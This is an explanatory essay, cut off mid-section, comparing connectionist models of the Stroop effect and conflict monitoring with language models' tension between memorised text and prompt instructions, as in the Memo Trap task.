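# Stroop and conflict-monitoring models as precedents for conflict within a single neural network

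## The Stroop task, neural networks and the question of conflict

A language model's training can make one continuation of a text very probable when the instruction in its prompt requires a different one. Psychologists study a similar conflict in people using the Stroop task, which John Ridley Stroop described in 1935. People see colour words in coloured ink and have to name the ink colour while ignoring the word. They slow down when the word names a different colour. In 1990 three researchers published a small neural network that performs the task and slows down in the same way, and later networks also measure the interference and respond to it. These models give "conflict inside one neural network" a fairly definite meaning, so they are a useful precedent for judging whether the phrase applies to a language model.

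Memo Trap is a simple language-model task in which the instruction conflicts with a familiar saying. The prompt asks for a quotation that ends in the word "heavy" and begins it with "Absence makes the heart grow", which usually ends in "fonder". McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, tested several families of language model on 936 such items. In most families accuracy fell steadily as the models got larger, and GPT-4 did worse than chance. Another task in the same collection redefines π as 462 and asks for its first digit, so the correct answer is 4 instead of the usual 3.

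Those models are old now, and later results are mixed. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) used Memo Trap again, this time to test models that write out their reasoning before they answer. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini improved as they reasoned for longer, while Claude Sonnet 4 became less accurate with any extended reasoning.

McKenzie and colleagues trace such failures to "two distinct sources of information", the text the network was trained on and the prompt it is given, which they say can conflict. That may be literally right. But a language model outputs only a list of probabilities at each step. A sceptic can reply that the network is a single function from prompts to such lists, that for this prompt it happens to give (say) 0.73 to "fonder" and 0.27 to "heavy", and that the two conflicting sources are a story people attach to the numbers afterwards. The output alone can't refute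 this, so settling the matter requires defining what would count as conflict inside the network and then finding evidence about what happens there.

### What happens in the Stroop task

Psychologists call a stimulus congruent when its two features call for the same response (RED in red ink) and incongruent when they call for different ones (GREEN in red ink). A control stimulus, such as a row of Xs in red ink, has a colour to name but no competing word. *On the Control of Automatic Processes* (Cohen, Dunbar and McClelland, 1990), which introduced the first network model, sets out four findings that any account has to reproduce.

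People read a colour word in about 350 to 450 milliseconds but take about 550 to 650 to name the colour of a patch or a row of Xs. Ink colour makes almost no difference to how fast people read a word, but an incongruent word, such as RED in green ink, typically adds about 100 milliseconds to naming the ink colour. A congruent word speeds up colour naming by only some 20 to 50 milliseconds.

Psychologists call this slowdown interference, and it is hard to eliminate. It persists even when the word appears above a colour patch instead of being coloured itself. Errors rise along with response times on incongruent trials, as LibreTexts' *Top-down Cognitive Control from Sustained PFC Firing* notes, but people mostly give the right colour. This matters for the comparison with language models because a competing response can still affect how a correct answer is produced, and measuring only accuracy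 would miss most of the effect.

Cohen and colleagues propose that the word interferes with naming the colour because practice has made reading the stronger skill. If the word interfered only because it was processed first, showing the colour early enough should make it interfere with reading. They cite an experiment by Glaser and Glaser in which the colour appeared as much as 400 milliseconds before the word and still did not interfere, so finishing order alone cannot explain the effect. For adults who read, saying the word is the prepotent response, the one that habit makes strongest whatever the current instruction is.

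Psychologists usually describe a successful trial as one in which the instruction overrides the habit. In the LibreTexts account, the weaker process, colour naming, gets extra support that lets it compete with reading. McKenzie and colleagues use "override" in the same direction when they write of models that fail to override what they learned in training. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, use it in the opposite direction, for a model that drops the user's stated condition in favour of a familiar solution. In one of their puzzles a pair of rabbits is "permanently infertile", so the population never grows. A reasoning model reinterpreted the condition as temporary infertility and worked out the well-known Fibonacci sequence. *Mitigating Cognitive Inertia in Large Reasoning Models via Latent Spike Steering* (2026) also uses the word in this second sense. Because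 the two senses describe opposite outcomes, "override" is ambiguous unless the writer specifies what overrides what.

### Units, weights and training

An artificial neural network consists of simple units with numerical connections between them. Each unit has an activation, a number that says how active it is at the moment. Each connection has a weight, which is positive if activity in the first unit pushes the second one up and negative if it pushes it down. To find a unit's net input, one multiplies the activation of every unit that feeds it by the weight of the connection, adds the results, and adds a constant called the bias:

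$$net_j = \sum_i a_i w_{ij} + b_j$$

Many networks, including the 1990 model, then pass this sum through the logistic function,

$$a_j = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-net_j}}$$

which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. The curve is steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends. A net input of 0 gives an activation of 0.5, and raising it to 2 gives 0.88. Starting from 4, the same increase of 2 only moves the activation from 0.982 to 0.998. A unit in the middle of its range therefore responds readily to new input and a unit near either end hardly responds at all. Moving a unit along this curve is a way to make it more or less responsive without touching the weights that bring it information, and the Stroop models use this to represent an instruction.

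Backpropagation adjusts the network's weights during training. It compares the network's output for an input with the desired output, works backwards from the difference to find how each weight contributed to it, and changes each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. A network trained many times on one kind of example tends to acquire strong connections for that kind, and Cohen and colleagues treat practice in people the same way.

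The direction in which activity can travel also matters. In a feedforward network, activity runs only from input to output. A recurrent network has loops, so a unit's activity can come back to influence that unit while the network is still processing the same input. Loops permit mutual inhibition, where two active units suppress each other until one dominates. The 1990 paper calls its Stroop network "strictly feed forward", whereas the 2001 measure of response conflict relies on response units that inhibit each other. This is one reason to be careful about which of the two models a comparison with language models draws on.

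### How a transformer arrives at its next word

In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) define a language model as a system that takes the words so far and assigns a probability to each possible next word. In practice, the models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. They have the same basic parts as the small networks, weights set by training and activations that depend on the current input, but arranged differently.

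A transformer turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a long list of numbers that also encodes the token's position. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, from 12 to 96 or more in the examples in Jurafsky and Martin (2025), an earlier draft of the textbook. Each layer contains a set of attention heads and a small feedforward network of more ordinary units. An attention head compares the vector at the current position with those at the current and earlier positions. It gives each a share of its attention according to how well they match, and copies information from them in those proportions. The weights that govern the comparison stay fixed after training, but the shares vary with the prompt. So the word "heavy" early in a prompt can affect what the model computes many tokens later.

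Attention heads and feedforward networks add their outputs to the vector they read, and the running total at each position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) uses this additive structure to rewrite the whole computation of a transformer with one layer of attention heads and no feedforward networks as a sum of separate paths from input tokens to output scores. The analysis leaves out a rescaling step called layer normalisation. One path runs straight from the current token to the output and helps carry regularities such as "Obama" following "Barack". Each head adds another path, through which earlier tokens raise or lower the scores of candidates for the next token.

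In a large model the final vector is still a sum of contributions, but later layers take the outputs of earlier layers as input, so changing one early head can alter dozens of later contributions. The separation in the small case shows that a single pass through a transformer can contain distinct sources of support for an output, but not that a given large model keeps habit and instruction separate.

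After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into one score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$. Only differences between logits matter here, since adding the same amount to all of them leaves every probability as it was. When just two candidates are in play, the softmax reduces to the logistic function of the gap between their logits.

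The system then picks a token, either the most probable one or a random draw from the distribution, appends it to the text and runs the network again. While the network computes one token, activity moves only from lower layers to higher ones, so a transformer is feedforward at that scale. Its only loop runs through the text it has already produced. For a language model, "episode" can therefore mean the computation of a single token or the writing of a whole answer. The rabbit puzzle involves the longer kind of episode, because the habit overrides the instruction over many sentences of reasoning, while the conflict in Memo Trap concerns only the next word. Here, an episode is the computation of one token unless the context indicates otherwise.

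Speaking of "training against instruction" is complicated because models also learn to follow instructions. Jurafsky and Martin describe instruction tuning, in which models train on hundreds of thousands of questions with answers and other instructions. The weights hold both the tendency to complete the proverb and the tendency to do what a prompt asks. The instruction supplies the word "heavy" and activates the second tendency, but any influence it has comes from training. The 1990 network is similar because both of its tasks use trained connections, and one got more training.

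### What counts as conflict

To make the sceptic's example more exact, suppose that only two candidates matter, and that in some model the components that store the saying add 3 to the logit of "fonder" while the components that carry the instruction add 2 to the logit of "heavy". The softmax gives probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. Now suppose that a model is given the prompt "The coin in my pocket is a", which contains no contrary instruction, and that a single component that encodes how common different coins are adds 3 to the logit of "penny" and 2 to the logit of "dime". The probabilities are again 0.73 and 0.27.

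An experimenter who switches off the instruction components in the first model will see "fonder" rise to 0.95. Switching off the component in the second model removes the support for both coins together and leaves them at 0.5 each. The first model had something in it that was holding "fonder" down, and the second had nothing comparable for "penny". (A component that looks single might divide further under a finer experiment. How many sources there are is an empirical question, and the answer can change with the tools.)

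As a working definition, a network is in literal conflict during an episode if it contains two sources of support for incompatible outputs, both are active in that episode, each affects the outcome, and an experimenter could change either one while leaving the other mostly unchanged. A source may be a pathway, a group of attention heads or a pattern of activity spread over many units. The outcome includes how long a response takes and how probable it is, as well as which response appears, because otherwise a source whose response did not appear could never count. "Literal" means that the claim is about parts of the mechanism and can turn out false. It does not imply that the network feels anything.

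Human Stroop performance fits the definition reasonably well. According to Cohen and colleagues, interference occurs where two active pathways feed into the same units and produce dissimilar patterns. The extra 100 milliseconds show that the word affects the response even when the person names the ink color correctly.

Uncertainty is easy to mistake for conflict. A model can spread its probability over several answers because the question is vague, it knows little, or several answers are acceptable. Conversely, a confident model may still contain conflict. In *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, Wang (2026) gave language models prompts that define "doctor" as "forest", then compared the probabilities of "forest" and the familiar associate "hospital" as a related word. For one small model, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, "forest" was roughly 3,000 times as probable as "hospital", which looks like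 complete success. But the ratio was about 19 million when "doctor" was replaced with "class", a word with weak associations. This comparison serves the same purpose as the row of Xs in the Stroop task, because the two answers stay the same and only the strength of the defined word's associations changes. Memo Trap has no such control, so low accuracy there might reflect a strong habit, a weak grasp of the instruction, or both.

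The definition is deliberately easy to satisfy, so meeting it shows little by itself. Even a pair of kitchen scales with a weight in each pan meets it, because the two weights can be changed separately and support incompatible outcomes. The neural case is interesting because one source of support is a learned habit and the other is a representation of what the current task requires. The definition also doesn't require the network to detect the conflict. Conflict monitoring, in which a system detects conflict and uses the signal to strengthen control, is a further capacity that needs separate evidence.

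A conflict between a person's desires involves much more than the Stroop effect does. Someone who wants to finish a piece of work and also wants to go to bed has two desires that each last beyond the moment and would affect other choices. The person can usually say what the desires are, weigh them, and regret leaving one unmet. A Stroop participant who takes an extra tenth of a second to say "red" needn't have any desire to say "green". The Stroop effect is a conflict between response tendencies, and a language model could have that kind of conflict without having desires.

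## The 1990 Stroop model: two pathways of unequal strength

The network that Cohen and colleagues described in 1990 has twelve units in its basic form. Two input units stand for the ink colours red and green, and two more stand for the words RED and GREEN. Each pair feeds its own pair of intermediate units, forming a colour pathway and a word pathway. Both pathways end at the same two output units, one for saying "red" and one for saying "green". The remaining two units are task demand units, one for naming colours and one for reading words.

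Activity travels only forward, from the inputs to the intermediate units to the outputs. Red ink excites an intermediate unit that has a positive connection to the "red" output and a negative connection to the "green" output, so support for one answer counts directly against the other. The two outputs are not connected to each other.

### How the network takes time to answer

A feedforward network normally computes its answer in a single sweep, which would make every response equally fast. To get response times, Cohen and colleagues let each unit respond to a running average of its net input. In processing cycle $t$ the average is

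$$\overline{net}_j(t) = \tau\, net_j(t) + (1-\tau)\,\overline{net}_j(t-1)$$

where $net_j(t)$ is the usual weighted sum plus bias, and $\tau$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly the unit follows its input. The average then goes through the logistic function, which gives the unit's activation $a_j(t)$.

If $\tau$ is 0.1 and a unit starts from 0 with a steady input of 2.20, its average is 0.22 after one cycle, 0.42 after two and 1.43 after ten, and it continues to rise towards 2.20. The averaging slows the units down, but with a constant stimulus they settle at the same activations that a single sweep, the case where $\tau$ is 1, would produce.

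Each possible response also has an accumulator, a running total that starts at 0 on every trial. In each cycle the accumulator for response $i$ changes by a random amount with the average

$$\mu_i = \alpha\,\bigl(a_i - \max_{j \neq i} a_j\bigr)$$

On each cycle, the model adds a random amount to each response's accumulator. The mean of this amount is $\alpha$, set to 0.1, times the lead that the response's output unit has over its strongest competitor, and the standard deviation is 0.1. The units also receive noise. The network responds when one accumulator reaches 1, and its response time is the number of cycles this takes. A small lead therefore produces a slow response and, because of the noise, sometimes a wrong one.

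### The instruction as an outside input

Every intermediate unit has a negative bias, −4 in the basic simulation, so at rest it sits on the flat lower end of the logistic curve, with an activation of about 0.02. Switching on the colour-naming unit adds 4 to the net input of both intermediate units in the colour pathway. This cancels the bias and brings their net input to 0, where the curve is steepest and the activation is 0.5. The units in the word pathway stay at −4, where new input affects them much less.

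The task demand unit adds the same amount to both colour units, so it carries no information about which colour is on the screen. It only makes the pathway more responsive, through ordinary addition and the uneven slope of the curve. Its connections are the same type as all the others in the network. Cohen and colleagues contrast this with an earlier model by Schneider, in which attention needed a special kind of connection that multiplies signals.

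In the simulations, the experimenter decides which task demand unit is on. The 1990 paper assumes that in a person some other module, which it doesn't try to model, interprets the task instructions and sends the result. The network therefore shows how a represented instruction can affect processing, but not how a system gets from a sentence such as "name the ink colour" to the right unit.

### Training

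The researchers trained the network on four patterns. Two paired the colour task with red or green ink, and two paired the reading task with the word RED or GREEN. A colour and a word never appeared together, so backpropagation never adjusted the weights to handle a conflicting stimulus. The researchers reasoned that people rarely meet such stimuli in ordinary life.

Both word patterns appeared in every pass through the training set, while each colour pattern had a one in ten chance of appearing. Word patterns therefore came up about ten times as often, and this extra practice makes the word pathway stronger. Ratios from 5:1 to 20:1 gave comparable results once the researchers readjusted other settings.

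Incongruent stimuli helped determine how long training lasted, but not the direction in which the weights changed. Training stopped when the network could respond correctly to all twelve test stimuli, including the incongruent ones, within 50 cycles.

The researchers also set part of the network by hand before training. They started the connections from the input units to the intermediate units at +2 or −2, assuming that people can already tell one colour or written word from another before they learn to name them. Only the connections from the intermediate units to the outputs started as small random numbers. The researchers chose the biases of the intermediate units and the strengths of the connections from the task demand units, and kept both fixed during training.

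### A worked example

After training, the connection from the RED input to its intermediate unit had a strength of 2.63. The corresponding connection for red ink had a strength of 2.20. Cohen and colleagues use these numbers to work out how active each unit becomes without support from a task demand unit, and the same arithmetic gives the values with support:

| Intermediate unit | From the stimulus | Bias | From the task demand unit | Net input | Activation |
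|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word, unsupported | 2.63 | −4 | 0 | −1.37 | 0.20 |
| Colour, unsupported | 2.20 | −4 | 0 | −1.80 | 0.14 |
| Colour, supported | 2.20 | −4 | 4 | 2.20 | 0.90 |
| Word, supported | 2.63 | −4 | 4 | 2.63 | 0.93 |

When the task is to name the colour, the colour unit reaches an activation of 0.90 and the word unit only 0.20. The word unit is still well above its resting level of 0.02 and sends some activation to the outputs. When the task is to read the word, the word unit reaches 0.93 and the colour unit 0.14.

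The gap between 0.20 and 0.14 alone looks too small to explain why words disturb colour naming while colours hardly disturb reading. The rest of the explanation is that training also made the next set of connections stronger in the word pathway. Suppose, with invented round numbers, that these connections have a strength of 2 in the word pathway and 1 in the colour pathway. Each stimulus raises the activation of one unit in its pair and lowers that of the other, and the outputs depend on the difference between the two. That difference is about 0.80 for a supported colour and 0.20 for an unsupported word.

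When this network's task is to name the ink colour of the word GREEN printed in red, the "red" output receives 0.80 × 1 − 0.20 × 2 = 0.40, and the "green" output receives −0.40. Their activations are 0.60 and 0.40, so the accumulator for "red" gains about 0.02 per cycle and takes about 51 cycles to reach 1 (ignoring noise and the time activity takes to build up). It would take about 26 cycles with no word present, and about 19 with the word RED.

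When the task is to read, the model takes about 14 cycles to respond to a word alone, and an incongruent ink colour adds less than one. A single difference in strength between the two pathways therefore makes reading faster than colour naming, and makes words interfere strongly with colour naming while colours barely interfere with reading.

In the example, as in experiments, an incongruent word slows the response more than a congruent word speeds it up. Cohen and colleagues explain this mainly by the shape of the logistic curve. The correct output unit is already on the upper, flattening part of the curve, so extra support raises its activation less than equal opposition lowers it. With the invented numbers above, most of the imbalance arises simply because halving the rate of accumulation adds more cycles than raising it by half removes. Either way, a single mechanism can produce both the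 slowing and the speeding, whereas several earlier researchers had proposed separate mechanisms for them.

### How well the model matches people

For the basic Stroop effect, Cohen and colleagues ran 100 trials in each condition and compared the results with human data from Dunbar and MacLeod (1984). The network reproduced all four standard findings. The researchers converted cycles into milliseconds by fitting a straight line to the human data, so the pattern across conditions is a much better test of the model than the match in overall speed.

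The model also simulated a picture-naming experiment by Dunbar (1985), in which people named pictures of five animals while ignoring a word printed on each picture. Words that were possible answers, such as HORSE, slowed people more than other animal words, such as GOAT. The average times were 781 and 748 milliseconds, compared with 657 with no competing word and 634 with a congruent one. The model gave 777, 750, 664 and 628. It did so because the researchers gave the outputs for unused answers a small extra bias, which they set to −0.1 to fit the data.

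The timing experiment by Glaser and Glaser (1982) was a harder test for the model, because its results had counted against the idea that words interfere simply because people process them sooner. Cohen and colleagues switched on the network's colour input before or after the word input, at intervals that matched the experiment. An early colour input had little effect on reading, because without task support the colour pathway was too weak to produce much activity, however long it had. This supports the claim that the strength of the pathways matters more than the order in which they finish.

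The fit was imperfect. Colours that appeared before the word had a slight effect in the network, which Glaser and Glaser had not found in people, although Neumann found evidence that such an effect can occur. People also showed very little interference when the word came more than 200 milliseconds before the colour, while interference in the network grew. Cohen and colleagues suggest that people habituate to a word that has been on the screen for a while, which the model cannot do. They also had to change the resting bias from −4 to −4.9 for this experiment, which they justified by arguing that people can ignore a word more easily when it is separate from the colour patch.

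A further simulation varied the activation of the task demand units. Colour naming needed more activation from these units than reading did to reach the same speed, and it needed more when competing with a word than with a weaker stimulus. Reading also slowed as this activation was reduced, so even the strongest pathway in the network depended on the instruction to some degree.

### Practice and the idea of automatic processes

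Psychologists had often explained the Stroop effect by saying that reading is automatic (fast and independent of attention), while colour naming is controlled (slow and dependent on attention). They usually judged a process to be automatic if it was faster than another process and interfered with it, but the slower process did not interfere in return.

MacLeod and Dunbar (1988) showed that this test can classify the same process as either automatic or controlled. They taught people to call four unfamiliar shapes by colour names, then showed them the shapes in coloured ink. After one day of training, with 72 trials for each shape, people were still over 100 milliseconds slower to name the shapes than the ink. An incongruent ink colour interfered with naming the shape, but the shape had no effect on naming the ink. By the usual test, colour naming was therefore automatic, although it counts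 as controlled when the competitor is a word.

The participants kept practising the shapes for 20 days, completing 2,520 trials per shape. After five days, shapes and colours interfered with each other. By the end, people named the shapes slightly faster than the ink colours. The interference had also reversed direction, so the shapes now interfered strongly with colour naming, while the colours had much less effect on shape naming.

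Cohen and colleagues simulated this by adding an untrained shape pathway to their network and giving it the same number of practice trials that people had received. The interference reversed in the network too. At the start, the colour pathway was stronger than the untrained shape pathway, although its connections were the same as when it was weaker than the word pathway. Whether a response is prepotent therefore depends on what it competes with, and the model can explain the reversal without treating automatic and controlled processes as different in kind.

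The model initially failed to match two features of the human data. Its early shape naming was far too slow, so Cohen and colleagues added a slower, indirect route for shapes, with connection strengths chosen to fit. At the halfway point, people showed substantial interference in both directions, but the network showed only a little. Cohen and colleagues did not solve this second problem.

The 1990 paper also doesn't claim that all processes differ only in strength. Someone who has just learned that a certain shape means "orange" may have to recall the word slowly and with effort, by remembering that the shape looks like Florida. The paper treats this as a separate kind of processing that practice gradually replaces with a direct pathway. It argues that colour naming is well past that stage, so interference from words is not evidence that colour naming works in a fundamentally different way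 from reading.

### Are reading and colour naming really alike?

Kanne, Balota, Spieler and Faust (1998) challenged this last claim by varying the number of colours and words in the task. As the number increased, people's colour naming slowed more than their reading. In their simulations of the 1990 model, the pattern reversed and colour naming got faster. If the same architecture can't produce both patterns, the two tasks may differ in more than strength. Kanne and colleagues suggested, for example, that colour naming goes through an extra stage that represents meaning.

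Cohen, Usher and McClelland (1998) replied in *A PDP Approach to Set Size Effects Within the Stroop Task* (PDP stands for parallel distributed processing, a style of network model). They argued that the simulations had omitted a central principle of the theory, that attention puts all the relevant units at the most responsive point of the curve. With two possible answers, the positive and negative connections to each output balance, so the outputs rest at 0.5 on their own. With four answers, the connections don't balance, so something has to correct the resting level.

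They took the connection weights from one of Kanne's networks, added this correction, strengthened the effect of the task demand units and made the unused colours and words less responsive. Colour naming without a competing word now took 32.5 cycles with two colours and 37.4 with four, while reading went from 24.2 to 27.2. The model's times accounted for 91 per cent of the variation in the human averages.

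This correction gets the direction right but not the size. Colour naming still slowed less than it does in people, reading slowed too much, and congruent words helped more than they should. The correction also required a different bias for each task and each number of colours, six values in all, and the modellers chose another setting through a limited search. There is a theoretical reason for these adjustments, but the network has no mechanism for finding them, so the modellers supply them from outside, as they do the instruction itself.

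In the same reply, Cohen and colleagues accept that reading and colour naming probably differ in important ways. They defend the narrower claim that relative strength explains the Stroop pattern, whatever the other differences are. This claim is enough for the question of conflict, because two pathways can support incompatible answers even if their structures differ.

They also identify the model's use of negative connections between layers as a limitation. A blurred three-letter word might start with R or P, continue with E or F, and end with D or B, with RED the only word that fits. But if each possible letter excites the words that contain it and equally inhibits the words that don't, the effects of the two candidates in each position cancel out and RED gains no activation. The problem disappears if the words inhibit one another instead, and by 1994 Cohen and Huston had built a simplified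 recurrent version of the Stroop model that works this way.

### Did the modellers build the conflict in?

A more basic objection is that the network has two competing pathways because its designers built them in. They chose which units handle colours and which handle words, and they made each task demand unit support one pathway. Training set the pathways' strengths but could not have merged or rearranged them. Nobody lays out a language model this way, so it matters whether networks can learn a similar division.

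Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, trained a system that leaves more of the organisation open. It contains two recurrent networks with the same number of units, the same connectivity and the same inputs. One produces a default set of action probabilities, $\pi_0$, and the other can replace them with its own, $\pi$, which determine what the system does. Training maximises

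$$E_{\pi}[R] - \lambda\,\bigl[L(\pi_0) + L(\pi \mid \pi_0)\bigr]$$

Here $E_{\pi}[R]$ is the expected reward and $\lambda$ sets the weight of two penalties. $L(\pi_0)$ penalises complexity in the default network. $L(\pi \mid \pi_0)$ penalises the other network for departing from the default. The researchers measure this departure by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they differ.

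On the Stroop task, the default network came to ignore both the instruction and the ink colour and respond only to the word, while the other network used the instruction. The two networks diverged most when the system had to name the colour of an incongruent word, and response times followed much the same pattern. When Moskovitz and colleagues switched off the second network in a separate navigation task, the system ignored its instructions and went to the destination that had been most frequent in training.

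The same design reproduced the reversal that MacLeod and Dunbar found with shapes. In a test close to the original training scheme, the system practised with only colours or only words, then named the colour correctly on most incongruent trials, but with interference. So a network can learn, without conflicting examples, which information to treat as habit and which to use for control.

The experiment answers only part of the objection, because the researchers still supplied two networks and penalized complexity in only one. They didn't specify that this network should read words, but they did ensure that it would favour simple, frequent responses. The experiment doesn't test whether a single network without a built-in boundary would develop such a division on its own.

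Two tasks share a representation when they use the same units inside the network. In their 2021 review, *Rationalizing constraints on the capacity for cognitive control*, Musslick and Cohen report that networks tend to develop shared representations when tasks depend on overlapping features of the stimulus. Sharing speeds up learning and helps with new tasks, but it makes the tasks interfere with each other when the network performs them at the same time.

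Musslick and Cohen's example adds a third task to the Stroop pair, pointing to indicate what the word says. A network can learn this quickly by reusing the units it already has for reading. But if it has to point and name the ink colour at the same time, activating the word units for pointing also feeds the spoken response, which interferes with naming the colour. Separate units for pointing would avoid this interference but take longer to learn. Musslick and Cohen conclude that control is needed because tasks share units, and that its purpose is to let only one task use them at a time.

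An experiment by Shaffer (1975) illustrates the same point in people. As Musslick, Saxe and colleagues describe in *On the Rational Boundedness of Cognitive Control*, participants learned to repeat speech aloud while typing a written text. Even after long practice, they could hardly type the speech while reading the text aloud. Both combinations involve listening, looking, speaking and typing, but in the second, each task needs the internal representations of both sound and spelling.

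How a network is trained also affects how much its tasks share representations. *Navigating the Trade-Off between Multi-Task Learning and Learning to Multitask* (2020) reports that training on one task at a time generally leads to shared representations, since sharing causes no errors when only one task is active. Training on several tasks at once causes errors wherever the tasks share units, which pushes the network toward separate representations. Earlier studies had shown this in small networks with simple artificial tasks, and the 2020 paper finds the same tendency in deeper networks.

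These findings make the 1990 layout fairly plausible for the original Stroop tasks. Reading and colour naming depend on different features of the stimulus, so merging their early stages would bring little benefit. Both tasks need the same spoken responses, so it makes sense for their pathways to meet at the output. The findings don't show that every habit and every instruction will end up in separate parts of a network. When two tasks draw on the same features, a network that learned them one at a time may well use many of the same units for both.

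The fixed task demand connections are less of a problem. Cohen and colleagues mention that the network could learn them in other simulations, though they don't explore the consequences. *Attention to task structure for cognitive flexibility* (Zhang, Senoussi and Verguts, 2026) provides a more recent example. Its networks receive one cue indicating which feature of the stimulus matters and another indicating which finger should respond. In some of the networks, the cues control gates on the stimulus information, and training determines how each cue sets the gates.

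The cue-controlled networks handled new combinations of familiar cues better than an ordinary feedforward network, but only after sufficiently varied training. In an environment with three features and three fingers, cue-controlled networks trained on six of the nine combinations were 66 to 95 per cent accurate on the remaining three, compared with 49 per cent for the feedforward network. After training on only three combinations, all the networks scored around 25 per cent or below.

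In *How the Stroop Effect Arises from Optimal Response Times*, Prabhakaran, Grasemann and colleagues (2025) use a different kind of network, made of two self-organising maps. These are grids of units in which training places similar items near each other. One map represents 16 colours and the other the sounds of their Spanish names. Within each map, nearby units excite one another and all units inhibit one another. The model names a colour by passing activity from the colour map to the word map, which settles until one name is sufficiently certain. A competing word enters the word map directly.

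The model named every colour correctly with a congruent word, 87.5 per cent with no word and 83 per cent with an incongruent one. Compared with a congruent word, correct responses took about 36 steps longer with no word and about 55 steps longer with an incongruent one. Prabhakaran and colleagues argue that the Stroop effect is a side effect of using all available information. If words usually agree with what a person is trying to name, using them makes naming faster on average but slower in the rare cases where they disagree.

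This is an interesting explanation for interference, but the model does little to answer the objection about built-in pathways. The researchers designed the two maps separately, and they chose the strength of the word input by trying values from 0 to 1 and keeping the one that best balanced speed against errors. The model only names colours, so it can't explain why colours don't interfere with reading. It also gets the relative sizes of facilitation and interference wrong. Compared with no word, a congruent word shortens the model's response time by about 36 steps and an incongruent word lengthens it by only about 19, whereas in people the slowing is clearly larger than the speed-up.

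Together, the learned networks make it reasonable to expect some division between habit and instruction, though not necessarily a clean one. Determining how separate the two are in a particular network requires experiments.

### Is the 1990 network in conflict?

The 1990 network meets the working definition of literal conflict. Suppose it receives the word GREEN in red ink while the colour-naming task demand unit is on. Both pathways are active, with the colour pathway supporting "red" and the word pathway supporting "green". Removing the word makes the response faster. Switching off the task demand unit leaves the word pathway stronger at both stages, so the network would tend to respond "green". An experimenter can change either pathway without affecting the other, because the two are not connected before the outputs.

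The network meets the definition of conflict without recurrence or mutual inhibition between its response units. Its gradual build-up of activity isn't essential either. With $\tau$ set to 1, the network computes its output in a single pass, and the word still makes the "red" output less active than it would otherwise be. Denying that a single feedforward pass can contain conflict would also mean denying that the standard model of the Stroop effect contains it.

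Strictly speaking, the definition also applies when the network reads an incongruent word, because the colour pathway is slightly active and slows the response by an amount too small to notice. Conflict in this network is a matter of degree, so the size of the interference is more informative than whether there is any.

The example also makes "habit against instruction" more precise. The task demand unit supports neither "red" nor "green". The conflict is between two learned ways of responding, and the instruction strengthens one of them. (An instruction in a prompt can do more than this, since a request for a quotation ending in "heavy" also supplies the answer.)

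The 1990 network has no mechanism for detecting that two responses are competing. It resets after every trial, so an incongruent stimulus does not change how it handles the next one. People adjust after an incongruent stimulus, and Cohen and colleagues list this adjustment among the things their model leaves out.

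## The 2001 conflict-monitoring model: measuring conflict and responding to it

The 1990 network names colours only because an experimenter switches on the right task demand unit and sets the strength of its input. In *Conflict Monitoring and Cognitive Control*, Botvinick, Braver and colleagues (2001) saw a similar gap in most theories of control, which described what control does to other processes but not how a system detects that it needs more control or could manage with less. Without such an account, they wrote, control is "a sort of homunculus", a little person inside the head who "just knows" when to step in.

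People seem to learn this during the task. In the Stroop task, interference is larger on the first one or two trials of a block than on later ones. It is also smaller when incongruent trials are common than when they are rare. After a mistake, people tend to respond more slowly and more accurately.

Botvinick and colleagues proposed that conflict signals a need for more control. Many theories already treated control as a way to keep simultaneous processes from interfering with each other. On that view, interference is a sign of too little control. The psychologist Daniel Berlyne had suggested in 1960 that conflict leads people to change what they attend to. In Soar, a problem-solving program from the 1980s, selecting incompatible actions at the same moment is one trigger for extra problem-solving. Most of this earlier work assumed the idea because it made sense. The 2001 simulations expressed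 conflict as a number that could be compared across tasks.

### A Stroop network with loops

For the Stroop task, the researchers used a network that Jonathan Cohen and Huston published in 1994. It keeps the main parts of the 1990 model, but connections between layers run in both directions, and the units within each layer inhibit one another.

Princeton University's *Conflict Monitoring and Cognitive Control (Botvinick et al., 2001)*, a re-implementation in code, gives a set of working values. Word units connect to the responses with a weight of 2.5 and colour units with a weight of 1.5, so reading is again the stronger habit. Units in the same layer inhibit each other with a weight of −2. Each task demand unit has connections of strength 4 to and from the units of its own pathway. (The conflict curves from this code differ slightly from the published ones, so the original settings may not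 have been identical.)

A trial begins with a preparation period, during which one task demand unit is on and inhibition keeps the response units from responding too early. Then the stimulus appears and this initial inhibition ends. If the stimulus is GREEN in red ink and the task is to name the colour, the "red" and "green" response units both start to become active. Each inhibits the other in proportion to its own activity, so the unit with more input inhibits the other more strongly and receives less and less inhibition in return. With enough input from the colour-naming unit, "red" wins, but it takes longer than it would if "green" had never become active.

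The loops also let a stimulus affect the task units. A written word sends activity back to the word-reading unit, which competes with the colour-naming unit. Cohen, Servan-Schreiber and McClelland (1992), in *A parallel distributed processing approach to automaticity*, explain why a model might need this feedback. They describe a patient of Brunn and Farah's whose brain damage made her tend to ignore the left half of space. When asked to mark the middle of a horizontal line, she marked too far to the right. A row of random letters above the line made no difference, but when the letters formed a word, her mark moved much closer to the true middle. The word had drawn her attention to its neglected left end. This is hard to explain with a network in which attention sends signals but never receives them.

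Mutual inhibition is the change that helps measure conflict. Botvinick and colleagues define conflict as the simultaneous activation of incompatible representations, and in these networks two units are incompatible if there is a negative connection between them.

### Putting a number on conflict

Berlyne had listed three requirements for a measure of conflict. It should increase with the absolute activation of the competing representations, increase with their number, and be highest when they are equally active.

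His own measure used entropy, a quantity from information theory that is largest when several possibilities are equally probable. For probabilities $p_i$ it is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

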